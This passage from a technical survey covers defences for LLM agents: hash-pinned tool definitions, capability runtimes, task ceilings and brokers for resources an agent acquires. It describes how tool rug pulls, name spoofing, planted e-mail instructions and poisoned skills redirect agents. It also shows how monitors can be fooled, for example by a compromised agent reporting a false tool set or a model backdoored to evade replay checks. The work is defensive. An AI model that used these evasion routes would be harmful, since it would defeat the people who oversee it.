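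*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any malicious change to what an approved tool does, which data it uses or which permissions it needs. In the paper's example, a "Daily Wallpaper" tool fetches a new desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on the server so that the tool, still labelled version 1.0, also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds.

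An approved tool can become malicious even if its original provider is honest. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a calculator tool whose maintainer loses control of his account six months after a developer installs it. In another scenario, an attacker buys a server's expired domain name, so every client of the old server now connects to the attacker's machine.

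Two tools can also share a name from the start. Bhatt and colleagues imagine an attacker who copies the name, description and argument format of a trusted "SecureDocs Scanner". The client may list two identical-looking tools or drop one, perhaps keeping whichever it found first. The names don't have to match exactly. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) points out that agents choose tools by name and description, so a client may prefer a malicious tool whose description seems to fit the task better.

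### The name and the object

If a host records an approval as "the assistant may use `pay_invoice`", the approval applies to a name. The host looks up that name at each call, and whatever tool it finds is treated as approved. An object-capability system would instead give the assistant a reference to one particular tool on one particular server. A second `pay_invoice` elsewhere would be a different object, and the assistant would hold no reference to it.

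That solves the problem of duplicate names but not the rug pull. A capability always leads to the same object, but that object's behaviour can change. The payments company controls the object behind the firm's reference. To notice a change, the clerk needs a record of what the tool was like when it was approved.

### Storing a fingerprint with the approval

A host can keep such a record as a hash, a short fingerprint that it computes from a text. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits from a text of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. A hash is not a capability, since anyone can compute it and it gives access to nothing. Storing it with an approval is called pinning, and the full procedure has six steps:

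1. The host puts the tool's definition into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no optional spaces, so that the same definition always produces the same text.
2. It computes the hash of that text.
3. It checks the provider's digital signature on the definition. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result.
4. When the clerk approves the tool, the host stores the hash with the grant, along with the provider's identity, the version and the permissions.
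5. Before each call, the host hashes the current definition and compares the result with the stored hash.
6. If they differ, it suspends the grant and shows the clerk both definitions.

In step 5, the host may need to fetch the definition again, because its saved copy of the tool list can be out of date. It should also give the model the same text it hashed, because otherwise the comparison would check a description that the model never reads.

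The signature is there because an original and an exact copy have the same hash. But an impostor could copy the signature too, along with all the fields that Bhatt and colleagues list for signing (name, description, argument and result formats, version and permissions), without forging anything. The signed text should therefore also name a key that the server has to prove it holds. The buyer of an expired domain would not have that key.

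### One added parameter

Suppose the clerk approved this definition of `pay_invoice`, shown here with line breaks for reading:

```
{"description":"Pay a registered payee",
 "inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"},
                              "payee":{"type":"string"}},
                "required":["amount","payee"],"type":"object"},
 "name":"pay_invoice"}
```

The host stores its hash, A. The assistant can choose a payee from the company's register but has nowhere to put an account number. A month later the server offers this:

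```
{"description":"Pay a registered payee",
 "inputSchema":{"properties":{"account":{"type":"string"},
                              "amount":{"type":"number"},
                              "payee":{"type":"string"}},
                "required":["amount","payee"],"type":"object"},
 "name":"pay_invoice"}
```

The new text adds 28 characters, `"account":{"type":"string"},`. The parameter is optional, so the assistant's usual calls would still work and the clerk would probably notice nothing. But the assistant can now include the account number from the stranger's e-mail in the call.

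The host hashes the new text with SHA-256 and gets B. Even a small edit typically changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, so similar texts don't get similar hashes. Because B differs from A, the host suspends `pay_invoice` and asks the clerk about the new parameter. The assistant can still read mail. If the server had only reordered the original fields, step 1 would have restored their order, the hash would still have been A, and the host would not have asked the clerk anything.

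### Signed definitions in ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues propose ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, as an extension to MCP. Providers sign each tool definition, and any change requires a new signed version. The definition can include a hash of the service's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts. ETDI can also use OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an online account. With OAuth, an identity provider issues tokens tied to a tool's version and to its scopes, which are named permissions. Widening a tool's scope requires a new version and a new approval.

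After verifying the signature, the pseudo-code handles three cases. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve it. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it logs "Tampering detected" and asks the user to approve the changed tool. If the version is older, local policy decides what to do.

The second case seems too lenient because one click restores the grant, even though changed content under an unchanged version number is more suspicious than an ordinary update. The third case also needs a firm default, because an attacker might offer an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

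Bhatt and colleagues link to a prototype but report no measurements and prove no theorems. They assume that the user and the host are honest, that providers keep their signing keys safe, and that both tool providers and client developers adopt the scheme. Signing achieves little if clients don't check the signatures. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly argues that security requires both evidence from the server and validation by the client.

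### A certificate for the whole tool set

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) ties approval to the agent's complete set of tools. Each agent has a certificate that records its model, its tools and limits on what it may delegate. The person, organisation or agent above it signs the certificate. Zhou calls this a "capability-bound certificate", although it records the tools without providing references to them.

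For each tool *i*, the certificate covers an identifier, a version, a hash *h* and permissions *P*. The fingerprint of the whole set is:

H = SHA-256(canonical({(id₁, version₁, h₁, P₁), …, (idₙ, versionₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)}))

A verifier recomputes H when the agent requests a credential and refuses the request if the result differs from the value in the certificate. A change to one tool therefore blocks access to all of them. If the payments company added `add_payee` and the host loaded it, the assistant would also lose access to the mailbox until somebody issued a new certificate. ETDI would require approval for only the new tool.

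Zhou proves that an agent with a changed tool set cannot pass this check unless somebody finds a hash collision or forges a signature. The proof assumes the reported tool set is accurate. A compromised agent could report its old tools while using a new one, so the list has to come from something outside the agent, such as a proxy that every call passes through.

The certificate also commits the agent to a particular model, and replay checks test whether the agent used it. A verifier runs the declared model again on recorded input and compares the outputs. If a substitute model passes *n* checks on independently chosen prompts, we can be 99% confident that it would fail on at most a fraction 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar prompts. For 100 checks, that is 4.5%. A model altered to misbehave only when a prompt contains one particular account number could easily stay below that rate.

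Replay works much better for some models than for others. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with randomness set to zero and made 15,120 pairwise comparisons. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same prompt matched in 98.7% of character positions on average, but two runs of Kimi K2.5 matched in 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched in 11.4%, so character matching can barely distinguish a rerun of Kimi from another model's output.

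The third part of the system is a log of interactions. Both sides sign each record, which contains hashes of the input, the output and the tool set, plus a hash of the previous record. An investigator could establish which tools the assistant had when it made a payment, and any later edit to the log would break the chain of hashes. The investigator still has to trust the log's operator not to leave records out.

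In a test with five agents and real calls to Claude, the system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an added tool and a replaced one. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls. Each staged attack broke a rule that the system explicitly checks, so the results show that the checks work as designed but give little evidence of how they would perform against attackers who try to avoid them. Hashing ten tools took about 5 microseconds, and the full process added roughly 0.6 milliseconds to an MCP call that normally takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

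### When the hash matches and the tool is still unsafe

The Daily Wallpaper attack would get past the main check in ETDI because the provider changed only the code on the server, leaving the tool's definition and its hash the same. A hash of the API contract wouldn't help either if the new code accepted the same requests. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but checking the published code doesn't show whether a remote server is running it.

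For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the name, version and API schema, and acknowledges that a provider could change the code behind them. The hash also omits the tool's description, which Invariant Labs' attacker rewrites. Zhou expects replay checks to reveal changes in a closed tool's behaviour, but this seems doubtful. If the replay uses the tool's recorded answers, the model receives the same altered text and responds in the same way. If the replay calls the tool again, it reaches the altered tool again.

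Confinement offers better protection where it is possible. If the wallpaper tool runs on the user's computer with a reference to the desktop picture but not to the documents, its new code cannot read the documents, even if nobody notices the change. A remote payments service is harder to confine because the company already controls the account it operates.

Frequent updates cause a different problem if a person has to review every change. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year at under 100 microseconds each. That computing time is negligible, as Zhou says, but the clerk would get ten questions a week. After months of harmless updates, many people would stop reading the questions. Zhou suggests approving ranges of versions, such as any release of `web_search` from 2.0 up to the next major version, and renewing certificates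 automatically. Both reduce the number of questions by accepting definitions that nobody has read, which partly defeats the purpose of the hash.

A firm could have one administrator review updates for everybody and immediately suspend only tools that spend money or delete data. Approving all description changes without review, as if they were only documentation, would be risky because the model uses descriptions as guidance. An authorisation gate that checks the arguments of each call reduces this risk, since a misleading description cannot expand what the gate permits.

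Finally, an unchanged tool can return harmful text. The assistant's mailbox reader would have the same hash when it delivered the stranger's e-mail as when the clerk approved the tool.

### What clients and skill loaders do now

MCP leaves it to the client to tie an approval to the exact tool that was approved. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) built a test client and changed a tool's definition after approval. Nothing in the protocol forced a second approval, and the result was the same with three independently written server libraries. Because the client was Rashidi's own, the test shows what the protocol permits, not how commercial clients behave.

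Shen and colleagues claim more broadly that current clients do not alert users to changed definitions, and *ChainWatch* (2026) also reports that clients have no built-in way to detect them. Individual products may differ or may have added a check since. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* presents a separate scanner that users can install to look for tool descriptions that have changed since approval. A scanner can report a change, but it cannot stop the next call unless it sits between the agent and the server.

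Asking the user to confirm every call is a weak substitute. Invariant Labs found that the confirmation window in Cursor, a coding program, did not show a tool's full input even in its extended view. In their demonstration, the hidden part included a private login key.

Skills have the same gap. Li and colleagues report that approval attaches to a skill's identity, not to a version of its content, so anyone who later changes the instructions inherits the original approval. They cite the security company Snyk, which found skills that started out harmless and were built to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them. Li and colleagues also report that the framework has no mechanism to tell users when an installed skill has changed.

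A skill is in one respect easier to pin than a remote tool, because its files are on the user's computer. A loader could hash the whole folder, including scripts, and refuse to run anything that had changed. It could also use hashes to recognise copies of the same file. Li and colleagues report that, in the July 2026 campaign that stole developers' keys, attackers distributed an identical installation file from seven locations. One hash would have matched all seven copies.

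But a folder's hash covers only what is in the folder. A script may name a software library without fixing its version, so the computer downloads whatever version is current when the script runs. A skill may also tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions. For those skills, a loader would also have to pin the outside material or block the download.

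## Letting an agent gain tools and resources without gaining authority

A hash can confirm that `pay_invoice` is the tool the clerk approved, but the assistant will keep encountering tools that nobody has approved. If the host refused to load any of them, the assistant could never learn a new task. *Agent libOS* starts from the less restrictive principle that an agent may change what it can request, but that this must not change what it may affect or where its information may go. If a host can enforce this, installing a skill or writing a tool gives the model new ways to make requests but no new authority.

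### Seeing a tool and being allowed to use it

Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software between an agent's model and the computer. It runs each agent as a process with its own identity and keeps three things apart:

- the visible tools
- the callable tools, which the runtime will look up by name for the model or for other trusted software
- the capabilities, which record what operations the process may carry out on which resources

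The paper writes A for the visible tools, C for capabilities over existing or external resources, and M for the limits of the current task. Its central rule is:

```
growth in A  ⇏  growth in C
growth in A  ⇏  growth in M
```

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". C can still grow, but only when the host decides to grant something.

Each capability is a record that the model cannot edit. It names a resource, such as a folder or one operation on a registered server, and the rights over it. It may also have an expiry date and a limit on uses. The model writes the resource's name as text, and the runtime looks for a matching record in that process's own set, much as Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor looked up entries in a C-list. As in CapScope, though, the model doesn't pick the record, so a request could still use a right meant for another purpose.

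Other runtimes also separate having a tool from being allowed to use it. In *Agentao* (2026), registering a tool makes it visible and callable, and a separate function decides whether to allow each call, refuse it or ask the user. That function first refuses calls on a fixed list of unsafe actions. In read-only mode it then refuses any tool not marked as read-only, so a tool wrongly marked as read-only would pass this step. *ToolFence* keeps two descriptions of the tools. The agent sees a catalogue that may contain text written by third parties, while the controller uses its own reviewed list of each tool's identity, arguments and effects. A hostile description can therefore mislead the model without changing the controller's list.

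### Six conditions for one operation

Before it carries out a request *r* from a process *p*, the runtime in *Agent libOS* tests six conditions:

```
admit(p, r) = live(p) and cap(p, r) and ceiling(p, r)
              and policyOrHuman(p, r) and budget(p, r) and primitive(r)
```

- `live`: the process is still running.
- `cap`: it has a capability for this operation on this resource.
- `ceiling`: the operation falls within the current task.
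- `policyOrHuman`: a fixed rule allows it, or a person has approved it.
- `budget`: enough of the process's allowance remains, for example of tool calls or computing time.
- `primitive`: the request goes through the runtime's own routine for that kind of operation.

A request must meet every condition, so a confirmation prompt can't make up for a missing capability. If the assistant has no capability to pay, the payment will fail even if the clerk clicks "allow". When the clerk approves a request that needs approval, the runtime checks the actual arguments and the state of the resource again before proceeding, in case something changed while the request was waiting.

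The last condition matters because a check placed further away can miss what a command does. For example, Git, a program that tracks versions of files, accepts command-line options and settings that can start other programs or send data elsewhere. A wrapper that blocks one obvious option may leave several others open. The runtime therefore gives the model a fixed set of Git operations instead of an unrestricted command line. It also switches off features through which a repository could run its own code.

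### Checking where information goes

An assistant may be permitted to read the mailbox and send e-mail, but the clerk would not want it to send one supplier's contract to another supplier. Capabilities alone allow this, because each operation is permitted. The runtime therefore adds a second check whenever an operation sends data out.

The runtime labels data with its sensitivity, whose it is and how far to trust it. When the runtime combines data from several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. The result keeps those labels even if the model seems to have ignored some of the data. The host keeps a separate register of destinations and the most sensitive data each may receive. By default, a destination missing from the register can receive only ordinary data. The model cannot declare a destination trusted.

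For some destinations, a person can make a one-time release of more sensitive data. The release covers one exact payload, one recipient and specific versions of the sources, and it does not change the labels. If the assistant changes the message, it needs another release.

An operation can also require a minimum level of integrity, a label for how reliable the data's origin is. Suppose the host sets this minimum for payments above the level it gives to incoming mail. A payment request based on the stranger's e-mail then fails, and a release cannot override this. But genuine invoices arrive by e-mail too, so the firm would lose much of the automation it wanted, because somebody would have to check each invoice and raise its label. Raising a label requires a capability that the runtime's ordinary memory tools cannot request.

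### A ceiling for the task

Capabilities may outlast one job. The assistant might keep a payment capability because it pays bills every Friday, but it has no reason to pay anyone while filing invoices on Tuesday. The host can therefore attach a "Task Authority Manifest" to each job. The manifest sets an authority ceiling, which limits the effects, incoming data and budget of the process and any process it starts.

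The runtime allows only what both the agent's capabilities and the host's ceiling permit. If Tuesday's ceiling excludes payments, the assistant can't use its Friday payment capability on Tuesday. An assistant without a payment capability can't make payments even when the ceiling allows them. The host sets the ceiling, and the agent's behavior, good or bad, doesn't change it.

If the host writes an empty list of permitted effects, the current version permits none, but if the host omits the list, the ceiling places no extra limit on effects. If the host supplies no manifest, the runtime creates one from the capabilities granted at launch. That manifest limits what the model can request later, but not what the host may grant. A developer who forgets the manifest therefore gets a much weaker guarantee than the paper's main description suggests.

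Four invariants tie the design together:

1. Changes that the agent makes to its tools, skills or processes never implicitly give it authority over existing resources.
2. The runtime sends a request to an outside service only if all six conditions hold and, where data leaves, the information check also passes.
3. Before first sending a request, it saves a record of what it is about to do, and it links the final outcome to that record.
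4. Restarting after a crash never sends a request again automatically.

The last two matter a great deal for payments. Suppose the assistant requests a payment of 480 and the computer crashes before the reply arrives. The payments company may have made the payment or may never have received the request. The runtime marks the outcome as unknown and treats a one-use payment capability as used. It may query the company about the outcome if the host has set up a way to do so, but it does not simply send the payment again.

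### Four changes to the assistant

Suppose the host starts the assistant to file the morning's invoices and grants it capabilities to read the mailbox and write to the invoices folder. The ceiling allows those two effects and also allows reading the folder, but it doesn't allow payments. The payments server stays connected because the assistant uses it on other days.

The clerk first lets the assistant install the third-party invoice skill. The skill gives the model new instructions and may make more of the runtime's built-in tools visible to it, perhaps including the one that calls the payments server. The assistant's capabilities and the ceiling do not change. If the skill's instructions include paying an invoice, the request fails for two separate reasons, because the assistant has no payment capability and the task excludes payments. The skill's legitimate work also fails at first, because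 the assistant cannot yet read the folder. The ceiling allows the host to grant that right.

Next, the assistant writes a tool to add up the day's invoices. In this runtime, such a tool is a TypeScript program that runs inside Deno, which executes JavaScript and TypeScript with restricted access. The tool can reach the runtime only through the function `libos.syscall`, which puts each request through the same checks as requests from any other tool. The runtime also rejects code that tries to import other modules. The new tool may help the assistant work faster, but it has no rights beyond those of the process that runs it. *Agent libOS* does not claim to prove that arbitrary TypeScript stays inside these limits.

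The assistant then starts a child process to handle one supplier's invoices. The child has its own memory, message queue and tools, but it receives only the capabilities that its parent passes to it, at the same strength or weaker, and its ceiling cannot be higher than its parent's. The runtime counts the child's work against the budgets of its parent and every process above it, so starting ten children does not multiply the budget by ten. Messages between parent and child keep their labels, so the assistant cannot use a child to make sensitive data look ordinary. *AgentCap* (2026) likewise prevents a child agent from exceeding its parent's authority, using signed capabilities that apply to one agent and one session.

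Restoring a checkpoint is the most dangerous change, because a checkpoint is a saved copy of the process from a time when its rights may have been different. Say the host saved one on Monday, when the assistant could make payments, and revoked that right on Tuesday. On Wednesday the assistant starts a new process from Monday's copy. The new process gets back Monday's memory, skills and self-written tools, but not the right to pay, because the runtime keeps only the saved capabilities that still hold and fit under the ceiling. The runtime also drops capabilities that have expired or allow a limited number of uses, and discards actions that the model had requested but that had not yet been carried out.

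Restoring the assistant does not reverse the payments it made on Monday. If Monday's memory contained the stranger's instructions, restoring it may also bring them back. The model may then try to make the payment, but the process can no longer make it.

The invariants have two exceptions, neither of which gives access to anything that already existed. A process that creates a new object in the runtime's memory receives a capability for it, as a parent does in the object-capability model. A package that the host has accepted may also come with a fresh, private copy of a set of files and rights over that copy only.

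### How well did it work?

The main test in *Agent libOS* ran 33 scripted tasks, in which no model chose the actions. Each task had a declared list of allowed and forbidden effects. Some scripts activated skills, ran self-written tools, forked child processes or reused checkpoints. The test compared the full runtime with versions that each lacked one component, and with three deliberately simple alternatives.

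| Version | Safe tasks | Unauthorised effects among those carried out | Allowed effects wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 33/33 | 0/119 | 0/119 |
| Without the approval check | 33/33 | 0/118 | 0/118 |
| Without separate memory areas for processes | 31/33 | 2/121 | 0/119 |
| Without weakening rights on a fork | 32/33 | 1/120 | 0/119 |
| Tools run directly | 13/33 | 20/29 | 0/9 |
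| Tools run after confirmation | 13/33 | 20/64 | 0/44 |
| Tools limited by category | 13/33 | 20/29 | 15/24 |

The full runtime also completed all 33 tasks. This matters because a runtime that refused every request would also have prevented every unauthorised effect. The tests with one component removed provide weaker evidence. Removing the separate memory areas let through two unauthorised effects, and removing the weakening of rights let through one, so most of the evidence for these components comes from a few cases. Removing the approval check let through none, so these tests don't show that approval prevented any harm, although it may do so in cases they leave out.

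The three simple alternatives show what happens when a wrapper does not check the resource itself. They do not measure the security of any real product, and the "category" version is not a container or an operating-system sandbox.

A second set of tests used a real model in 42 runs. Twelve of these covered four kinds of work: maintaining code, using a website, researching conflicting documents and analysing data. In the website task, for example, the agent had to issue one partial refund to a customer and ignore an instruction planted in the page. All twelve runs were safe and met the task's requirements, but twelve is too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If each run had an independent 22% chance of failing, all twelve would still succeed about 5% of the time.

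The other 30 runs formed 15 pairs. In each pair, the model started one run with a short list of tools and loaded more through skills, and started the other with a list of nearly all the tools. The ceiling on its authority was the same in both. Both versions reached the right result in all 15 runs, though only 13 in each also chose the right route and finished properly. The short list cut the tool descriptions in the first model call from 91,759 bytes to 7,649 and the average number of input tokens by about a third, but it raised the average number of calls per run from 3.7 to 6.6. Hiding tools is worth considering for cost and convenience, though it provides no security here.

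The same author built the runtime and the tests, used one model configuration and did not run AgentDojo, a widely used test of whether planted instructions can misdirect agents. The paper acknowledges these limits and claims results only for the cases it tested. The runtime is an ordinary Python program on an ordinary operating system. A local MCP server runs with the account rights of whoever runs the host, so malicious code in that server could bypass the checks, as could a shell or interpreter that the host has allowed. The code also has one acknowledged exception to the rule that checks come first, a read-only inspection of a Git repository.

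### When a call creates new authority

An agent can also gain authority from the result of a permitted call. For example, the assistant might open an account with a scanning service, request an access key, rent a computer or register another agent. These calls may add nothing to the runtime's own capability records. But an access key is a secret string, so if the service includes it in a reply, the assistant may be able to use it through any channel that reaches the service.

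Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that an agent with permission to obtain a resource does not necessarily have permission to use it. Large cloud companies already recognise part of this problem. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, requires one permission to start a machine and another to attach a particular identity to it, because the identity determines what the machine can access.

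Their design puts a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and every provider. Suppose the clerk lets the assistant spend $20 on one isolated machine that can read scanned invoices. The broker handles the purchase in six steps:

1. **Propose.** The assistant describes the machine it wants. The broker checks the request against the clerk's limits and issues a permit for the order, which gives no right to use the machine.
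2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or other resources that the order needs.
3. **Dispatch.** It saves the order and then sends it with a fixed key, so that a retry refers to the same order and doesn't buy a second machine.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider creates the machine, but the broker keeps it switched off or unreachable and holds its credentials in a vault.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the machine can actually do, including its network access, its attached identity and whether it can create further resources. If a relevant fact is missing, the broker assumes a proven worst case or stops.
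6. **Activate.** The broker considers the machine together with everything else that is active under the same controller. If the whole arrangement is within the limits, the assistant receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

Even after activation, each protected action needs its own permit from the broker, which works once and covers only that exact action. The broker checks the permit again when the action takes effect and stops the action if the clerk's policy has changed since the first check.

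### Three purchases that pass the usual checks

In the first of Zhu and Wang's cases, the order, price, payment and delivery receipt for the $20 machine are all correct, but the provider has delivered it with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. The machine must stay in quarantine even though the payment system worked correctly.

Better payment checks provably cannot distinguish a safe delivery from a dangerous one with the same transaction record. Two deliveries can share a record *z* even though one contains a harmless machine and the other an administrator credential. A monitor that receives only *z* must return the same decision *f*(*z*) for both. Approval activates the credential, and any other decision blocks the harmless machine. The monitor therefore has to inspect what arrived or have a reliable upper limit on what the provider could have delivered.

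In the second case, the clerk allows the assistant one active worker, meaning another agent or machine that acts for it. Four aliases of the assistant each sign up for a free worker. Because the workers are free, a spending limit would not block any of them, so the broker has to trace the aliases to one controller and count their workers together. A second grant to the assistant does not reset the count if the issuer, controller and policy version are the same.

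In the third case, the assistant buys a service under a rule that allows one active credential, then cancels the purchase and gets a refund. The credential still works. If the broker treated the refund as proof that the credential was gone, the assistant could buy another and hold two. Zhu and Wang therefore record payment, delivery and authority separately, so a refund changes only the payment record. The old credential counts toward the limit until the broker cuts off its use or the provider confirms its destruction, and the assistant's statement that it deleted its copy is not enough.

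If an order times out, the broker marks the result as undetermined rather than failed. It quarantines any resource that arrives later until the resource passes the usual checks.

### Why limits on separate fields miss combinations

A simple policy lists the allowed values for each field of a resource. Suppose the firm wants its assistant to be able to read private mail and publish the public price list. Its policy allows two actions and two kinds of data:

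```
actions: {read, publish}
data:    {private mail, price list}
```

The firm meant to allow only two pairs, but checking the fields separately permits all four, including publishing private mail. Listing the allowed pairs, (read, private mail) and (publish, price list), prevents this.

It doesn't deal with what the assistant could do with both. Once it can read private mail and write to a public page, it might paste the mail into the page as if it were part of the price list. If the firm wants to prevent this by never letting one controller hold both rights, the rule has to apply to the set of active capabilities. Zhu and Wang write such limits as a test Φ on a graph H of those capabilities and the links between them. With *r* for the right to read and *p* for the right to publish, the test gives:

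```
Φ({r}) = yes     Φ({p}) = yes     Φ({r, p}) = no
```

A check that sees one capability at a time cannot enforce this. A price limit doesn't help either, since both rights could be free.

Φ must be "downward closed", meaning that if it accepts a graph, it must also accept any version with fewer or weaker capabilities. It can therefore express "at most one worker" but not "at least one worker". This prevents an agent from evading a limit by splitting its purchases. If a set of capabilities is forbidden, any larger set that contains it is forbidden too, and the broker will refuse the first purchase that would produce a forbidden set. The agent may keep the permitted purchases it made before that.

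The order in which the assistant obtains permissions still matters, because if it obtains the right to publish first, it cannot then activate the right to read. A hostile message might persuade it to use its one choice on the wrong permission, which would stop the day's work without breaking any limit. *AgentCap* also lets a policy declare permissions mutually exclusive, and adds a program that checks rules before use for combinations that permit too much or too little.

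### What the acquisition tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties of their model, each of which depends on some or all of eleven assumptions about the broker, the providers and the policy. They tested an implementation on 60 scripted sequences of events, or traces, covering paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and child agents. It accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource.

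A separately written checker gave the same results on all 60 traces and on 40 more, and it rejected all 89 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. This makes a simple coding mistake less likely. But the same researchers chose the traces and defined the correct answers, so matching results cannot show that they considered every important attack.

They also ran six deliberately limited checks, such as one that looks only at the price. Each check accepted all 60 traces, including the 40 unsafe ones. They had built every trace to satisfy those checks, so the result illustrates the argument about transaction records but doesn't measure how often real payment systems fail.

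Another test used Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. It took MCP client code from two coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and put each through the same nine situations, for 18 cases in all. The two harmless cases finished normally. In the 16 unsafe cases, the broker never sent Docker an unauthorised request to start a container:

- Six cases stopped before the broker created a container, because the tool was unknown, information about the session was missing or someone had altered the request.
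- Eight stopped with a container created but not running. In these, the permit was missing, the intended action had changed, the policy had moved on or the container's configuration no longer matched.
- Two tried to reuse a permit after one authorised start, and the broker refused the second start.

The test shows that the pieces can work together on one computer when every request follows the planned route. It used no language model and contacted no outside provider. The checks take only about 2 milliseconds for a typical complete trace, excluding storage, network delays and the provider's own work.

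Getting the necessary facts from real providers may be much harder. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public items, mostly from specifications for payments, commerce, agents and tools, for 39 facts that activation may need. The fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 pairings, and no item supplied all 39. A firm would need provider-specific code to find out what each machine, account or key can actually do.

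### What has to pass through the broker

The most demanding assumption is that every acquisition, activation and protected effect passes through the broker. The host therefore has to confine the assistant before it can rely on the broker. If the scanning service shows its new key in a web page that the assistant can read, quarantine has already failed. Zhu and Wang's connections to Codex CLI and Gemini CLI exclude general shell commands, direct network access and unregistered MCP servers, because an assistant with an open shell could sign up for a free account itself and the broker would have no record of it.

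Several other assumptions would be difficult to meet in an ordinary office:

- The broker can recognise two accounts as belonging to one controller. If it can't, the limit of one worker does not hold.
- The provider's description of the resource is authentic, and the broker's code covers every property that the policy mentions.
- The provider can say later whether a timed-out order succeeded.
- The final check and the protected action happen as one indivisible step. Checking a permit and then making an ordinary call to the provider is not enough, because the clerk might withdraw the right in between.

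Meeting the last assumption usually requires a gateway in front of the service, or a service that can itself accept and cancel single-use permits. The proofs also cover only resource types registered in advance with finite rules, because no algorithm can determine in every case which rights an agent could acquire.

This model does not cover ordinary tool installation. Installing the invoice skill creates no external account or credential, so the skill never enters quarantine and has to be controlled by separating visible tools from capabilities. Connecting the payments tool would fall within the model if the connection created a new access key. If the firm connected the mailbox as an ordinary tool and nobody added it to the broker's graph, a rule against holding both private mail and a public page would not block the combination, because the graph would include only the page.

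## Deciding the least authority a task needs

A host can use capabilities to limit what the assistant may do, but somebody has to decide what the limit should be. If the clerk types "pay the electricity bill", the assistant needs to read one bill and pay one company. Capabilities don't provide a way to work that out from the clerk's sentence.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) argues that nobody can know how much authority a program needs until someone makes a request. A program that gets its rights before then needs enough authority for everything anyone might ask of it. The user, or something that interprets what the user wants, therefore has to decide how much authority to grant at the time of the request.

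### Granting access by choosing

A powerbox turns a user's ordinary choice into a grant of authority. When a program wants to open a file, a trusted part of the system displays the file dialog. The user picks a file, and the dialog gives the program a capability for that file alone. *The Powerbox* (NowhereMan, 2006) explains that the program can otherwise start with almost no authority, such as read access to its own libraries. Because the user had to pick a file anyway, granting access takes no extra click.

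In the design proposal for capOS, a small operating system, the program must also be unable to control the dialog or read through it. Otherwise the program could click in the dialog itself or list the user's files. The dialog can also return a narrower capability, such as a read-only one.

CapDesk, a proof-of-concept desktop written in E, was designed around least authority, and Polaris applied the same principle to existing Windows XP programs. Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006), who built Polaris, claim in *Polaris* that starting most applications with only the rights they needed gave so much protection that security pop-ups became unnecessary. Karp, Stiegler and Close (2009) make a similar claim in *Not One Click for Security* about SCoopFS, a file-sharing program they built.

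Part of this carries over easily to agents. The clerk could select the electricity bill in a trusted dialog and pick the power company from the firm's list of payees. The host could then turn both choices into capabilities.

An unfamiliar tool is harder to authorise. Suppose the bill is a scanned image, and the assistant finds a text-recognition tool that nobody at the firm has used. An "Allow this tool?" prompt is not a powerbox, because the assistant chose the tool and the clerk only approves it. The clerk recognises the firm's bills but has little basis for judging a tool from its provider's description.

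In a closer equivalent, the host would ask the clerk which document the tool should read. The clerk would pick the bill, and the host would confine the tool, giving it only a read-only reference to that file and a way to return text. A bad tool could then misread one bill but could not reach the mailbox. This works only if the tool runs where the host can confine it, since a remote service could keep or share its copy of the bill. CapDesk and Polaris predate LLM agents, so they support this design only by analogy.

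### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission requests after seeing too many. *The Structure of Authority* warns that adding rights one at a time produces "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes" and lets users trade away their safety piece by piece. This argument is based on experience with software design, not on measurements of how people respond.

Tests of agent systems tend to count approval requests instead. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts an agent's rules, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. This suggests that a clerk would see few requests, but it doesn't show how carefully the clerk would read them. Shi and colleagues tested two extremes, a user who approves everything and a reviewer with strong security awareness. A busy clerk probably falls somewhere between them, but the tests don't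 show where.

### Rules written in advance

A developer could spare the clerk these questions by writing the rules beforehand, but can't know in advance which bill the clerk will want to pay. Shi and colleagues point out that rules broad enough for every task let attacks through, and that rules tight enough for one task block the others.

Some rules do hold for every task, such as a maximum payment. Developers can write these in a dedicated language such as AgentCap's, or as what Progent calls generic policies:

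```
forbid pay       when amount > 5000
allow  read_mail
```

Progent checks the generic policy first and consults the current task's rules only if the generic policy neither allows nor forbids the call. Task rules therefore cannot override the limit of 5,000, but they also cannot narrow a generic permission. Because the generic policy allows `read_mail`, as above, Progent cannot restrict the assistant to the power company's messages for this task.

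In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, a task rule cannot override a prohibition in the generic policy, but it can allow a tool that the generic policy never mentions. One of their experiments relies on this, with a generic policy that allows only read-only tools and task rules that add the rest. The algorithm therefore doesn't provide the stronger guarantee they state, that the combined policies never allow a call outside the set that the generic policy allows.

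### Progent: narrow freely, ask before widening

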